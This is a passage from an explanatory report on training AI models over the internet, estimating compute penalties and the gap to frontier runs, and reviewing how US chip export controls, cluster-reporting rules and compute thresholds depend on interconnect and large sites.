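Epoch AI's naive extrapolation to larger numbers of learners assumes that every eightfold increase multiplies the computing by 1.5. For N learners,

c = 1.5^(log N ÷ log 8)

Ten thousand is about 8 to the power 4.4, so the penalty is 1.5 to the power 4.4, or about 6. The result is sensitive to the starting figure. The 2.4-billion-parameter runs described earlier gave penalties of 1.25 to 1.35 for eight learners, depending on the baseline:

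| Learners | Starting from 1.25 | Starting from 1.35 | Starting from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

The tests described so far used at most 32 learners, so the extrapolation goes more than 300 times beyond them. The penalty could also grow faster than the formula predicts. When Sarfi and colleagues tested DiLoCo with a 512-million-parameter model, the loss was higher with 32 learners than with 8, and making up the difference would take about 2.4 times as much computing. The formula predicts at most 1.3 times. Their small model and short training probably exaggerated the effect, since larger models have tolerated extra learners better.

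Batch size is another problem. If 10,000 learners each used Covenant-72B's batch of 393,000 tokens, every step would process 3.9 billion tokens, 39 times the largest batch that Khona and colleagues tested. Smaller batches would avoid this, but each learner would then have less computing to do between exchanges.

Covenant-72B's way of exchanging updates would not work at that scale either. With 10,000 learners, each would have to download 20 TB per round, which would take more than three days at 500 Mbit/s. Nobody has shown that combining updates locally first would work with thousands of participants.

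Even with a sixfold slowdown, such a network would have a lot of computing power. Ten thousand servers working at the same rate as Covenant-72B's would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Dividing by 6 makes that equivalent to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single cluster, about an eighth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But the network would need 80,000 B200s.

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier models. The computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and that used in frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

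The gap has probably widened since then. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, but Grok 4 dates from 2025. Meta's Prometheus cluster, equivalent to 536,000 H100s, could do about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of its peak, almost 4,000 times Covenant-72B's total. To stay on the 20-fold trend, an internet run would have to reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2027. Neither Pluralis-8B nor CrowdGPT brings internet training closer to that total, although neither aimed to set a compute record.

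Even modest centralized projects are now larger than the biggest internet runs. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes Open Athena's plan to train a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. The run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total, and the project has only about ten full-time staff.

Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how large training runs over the internet could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, a network could do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as some frontier models of 2023 and 2024 required. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount could pay for an AI site able to do a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run.

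Both comparisons are loose. About 29,000 RTX 5090s at 40% of their peak would match Folding@home's record, so the same number of volunteers as it had then could contribute far more today. But Folding@home's machines worked on separate tasks and didn't need to synchronise. Bitcoin's chips can't train models, so that comparison only shows how much people will spend when a network pays them.

Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take only 2.8 years. Frontier runs would have grown almost 100-fold by then and would still be more than ten times as large, so by these figures internet training would run out of hardware before it caught up.

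### Is bandwidth still the main obstacle?

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit internet training soon, because developers have many ways to reduce traffic and have not yet combined them all. *Streaming DiLoCo*'s overlap, for example, could have hidden most of INTELLECT-1's waiting. Epoch thinks gathering enough chips is the harder task. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), from Pluralis, suggests that decentralised training may be further along than many researchers realise. Its examples include a 2021 run in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days what would have taken a server with eight V100s more than three months.

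Covenant-72B supports this view for the links between learners. Even with a 60 Mbit/s upload and a 500 Mbit/s download, its learners would have spent about 58% of their time computing, and overlapping the exchanges with computing could have raised that share. The evidence is much weaker for thousands of learners, because nobody has measured their computing penalty or shown that they can exchange updates efficiently.

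The supply of volunteers is also small compared with what frontier training needs. Pluralis-8B had room for only 60 machines at a time, and many of the 612 clients that asked to join were turned away. But even if all 612 had each contributed an RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak, they would have done only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, slightly less than Covenant-72B's training used. Matching Grok 4's training compute in that time would take about 690,000 such cards without any slowdown, or 1.2 million with a 1.8× slowdown.

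The shortage of hardware is partly a bandwidth problem, because the chips inside a learner still need fast links. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each learner would need about seven of the eight-GPU servers used for Covenant-72B, joined by a fast network, and few volunteers own such a cluster. Pipelines with compressed activations avoid this requirement, but the largest such run so far trained a model of only 8.6 billion parameters.

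## What chip export rules and training limits assume about interconnect

In October 2022, the US government made the speed of a chip's links one of two tests for whether companies needed a license to sell it to China. It dropped the link test a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips with slower links so that they could be sold there without one. Governments and researchers have also drawn up limits on AI training itself. Many of these are based on the assumption that a frontier model needs a large cluster of closely linked chips, which is hard to hide.

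### The 600 GB/s threshold

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), companies needed a license to sell a chip to China if it reached both of these limits:

- Its links to other chips, not counting ordinary memory, carried at least 600 GB/s in total. Both directions count, so this means 300 GB/s each way.
- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 300 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

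The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Its policy was to refuse most licenses. It probably included link speed because training a large model takes many chips that exchange data quickly. The link test also exempted gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 but has no NVLink, so Nvidia could keep selling it in China.

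The A100 was just above both limits. Nvidia therefore made the A800 for Chinese customers, with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, with NVLink cut from the H100's 900 to 400 GB/s. Both kept the full AI arithmetic speed of the original chips. Link speeds in this table are the sum of NVLink and PCIe slot bandwidth in both directions.

| Chip | Processing score | All links | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
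|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | license | license |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 GB/s | free | license |
| H100 | 15,824 | 1,028 GB/s | license | license |
| H800 | 15,824 | 528 GB/s | free | license |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 GB/s | free | advance notice |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 GB/s | free | free |

Chinese companies could thus buy the H800 freely, although it does three times as much arithmetic per second as the restricted A100.

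### Why the US dropped the link test

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the bureau was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a test. It cited public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains more specifically that the bureau had learned that some chips outside the old limits were almost as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It did not name the chips, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 efficiently on H800s.

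(One reply to a public comment in the same document states that the bureau is keeping the link test. The new thresholds contain no link speed, so this is probably a drafting error.)

A datacenter chip now needed a license if its processing score was at least 4,800, regardless of its interconnect bandwidth. It also needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of 19.4. A chip with a quarter of the H100's area and a quarter of its processing score would score only 3,956, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a license too.

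The bureau added the density test to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. This nearly reverses the thinking behind the 2022 threshold, because the bureau would have had little reason to worry about small chips if slow links kept buyers from combining them.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has 15% of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed but the same NVLink bandwidth. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government now required a license to export the H20 and any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both. Interconnect bandwidth could again determine whether a chip needed a license, this time through an instruction to one company instead of a published threshold.

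### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some chips in January. The bureau now reviews applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, even though it has more memory bandwidth than the H800, which the US restricted in 2023, and its NVLink is 2.25 times as fast. The policy sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, but exporters must report it for each chip and an independent US laboratory must confirm it. Exporters may send China at most half as many units of a product as they ship to customers in the United States.

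A second change took effect on 19 November and concerns chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license for chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide computing with a total score above 12 million to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

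That is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak for 100 days, they could do 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B but about 1/200 of Grok 4's total.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The definition sets no minimum speed for the links between sites. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists no change that restores a limit on a chip's own links. The bureau also extended the license requirement to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

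### Why large clusters are easier to regulate

Interconnect also matters for rules that never mention it. If chips have to be close together to train a frontier model, the developer needs a very large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a set of slides on the governance of training, lists four features that make such sites convenient for regulators. The sites are detectable, their computing power is measurable, suppliers can deny chips to particular buyers, and few companies own the sites. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much as 80,000 households.

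President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large clusters to the government. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, were connected by links faster than 100 Gbit/s, and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The order also covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

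Other rules are based only on the amount of arithmetic used in training, regardless of where the chips are. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2025 California law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Proposed international limits are much lower. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow clusters more powerful than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. Such a treaty would depend heavily on inspectors' ability to find the chips.

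### Limiting a chip's links in hardware

A government could also restrict which chips a buyer can connect. In a 2024 RAND working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set" design, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. The buyer can use the group normally but can't join many groups into a supercomputer. Governments could then exempt these chips from export controls, which would let companies sell fast chips for small-scale uses.

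The size of the group would determine how useful the chips are and how much training they allow:

| Fixed set | Memory | FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 20.7 TB | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

Eight H100s are too few to run a trillion-parameter model, which needs 2 TB for its 16-bit weights. A rack of 72 Rubins could run one easily, but in 100 days it could also do twice as much training as Covenant-72B required. As models grow, buyers will need larger groups for ordinary use, and each group will be able to train more. Operators would also need a way to replace failed chips without opening the group to other chips, and the limit would not affect chips that companies have already sold.

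Training methods that communicate less weaken any limit based on communication, including those in government definitions and those manufacturers build into chips. Kryś and colleagues still see a use for controls on networking equipment inside servers and on memory bandwidth and latency. Their suggestion makes sense because the chips within a learner still need fast links.

### One owner or many

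Kryś and colleagues argue that policy debates often confuse what they call distributed and decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run over several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and no central body coordinates the run. Both can use the same low-communication methods, but they create different problems for regulators.

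Distributed training mainly helps the largest companies, because it lets them keep growing when no single site has enough power. Their identity and chip purchases remain visible. Kryś and colleagues see a greater risk in "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that no provider sees a workload above the legal threshold. The threshold would still apply, because the total arithmetic stays the same, but a regulator would find it harder to learn that the developer had crossed it. Kryś and colleagues think providers could detect such runs by sharing information and verifying customers' identities, but that work on both is too slow.

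Decentralised training could give many more groups access to advanced models, and might leave nobody able to stop a run. Today, even a model with public weights needs an expensive cluster to run at scale, and a government can shut that cluster down. A network in which machines coordinate directly with one another would have no central point to shut down. Kryś and colleagues note that no training system had become fully decentralised by 2025. The later Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs still relied on a validator or a central service.

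They see benefits in decentralisation as well as dangers. It could keep a few companies from controlling AI and let hospitals or individuals contribute to training without handing over private data. They recommend judging it by how much risk it adds beyond what other models already pose.

Their account of the technology is somewhat optimistic. They estimate that chips training over the internet could spend 97% of their time computing by synchronising every 500 steps, but the estimate leaves out the extra computing that learners need.

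### Does such training already undermine the rules?

Rules tied to link bandwidth or a single site are arguably unreliable. The 2022 link threshold lasted only a year. The executive order defined a cluster as machines in one data center, but about five weeks later Google announced its first Gemini model, which it had trained across several. Regulators who look only for giant sites would also miss a run like Covenant-72B's, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 10²³ that the European Commission treats in its guidelines as a sign of a general-purpose model.

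*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues the opposite. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier run, even when they combine several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. The article adds that even the smaller sites would be too big to build in secret, and that connecting them would require visible construction. The argument about the number of chips is the strongest of these because it holds no matter how little the chips communicate.

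Reinforcement learning could weaken this view, as Transformer acknowledges, because much of the computing can run on scattered machines. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told the publication that the effect was very uncertain. Cursor has since used scattered machines for reinforcement learning when training Composer 2. That run was distributed rather than decentralised because one company directed it, so regulators would know which company to question.

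The two sides partly address different questions. For rules meant to track the most capable models, training runs over the internet give little cause for concern, because the largest used thousands of times less computing than a leading company's cluster can do in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to remain useful, because low-communication methods change where developers can place chips but don't reduce how many they need.

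The EU's threshold is easier to reach because it is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP. An internet run would need only about 21 times Covenant-72B's compute to pass it, even if frontier runs had moved far ahead by then. The resulting model would probably be weaker than one trained on a single cluster with the same compute, because the total counted toward such thresholds includes the extra arithmetic that slow links make necessary.
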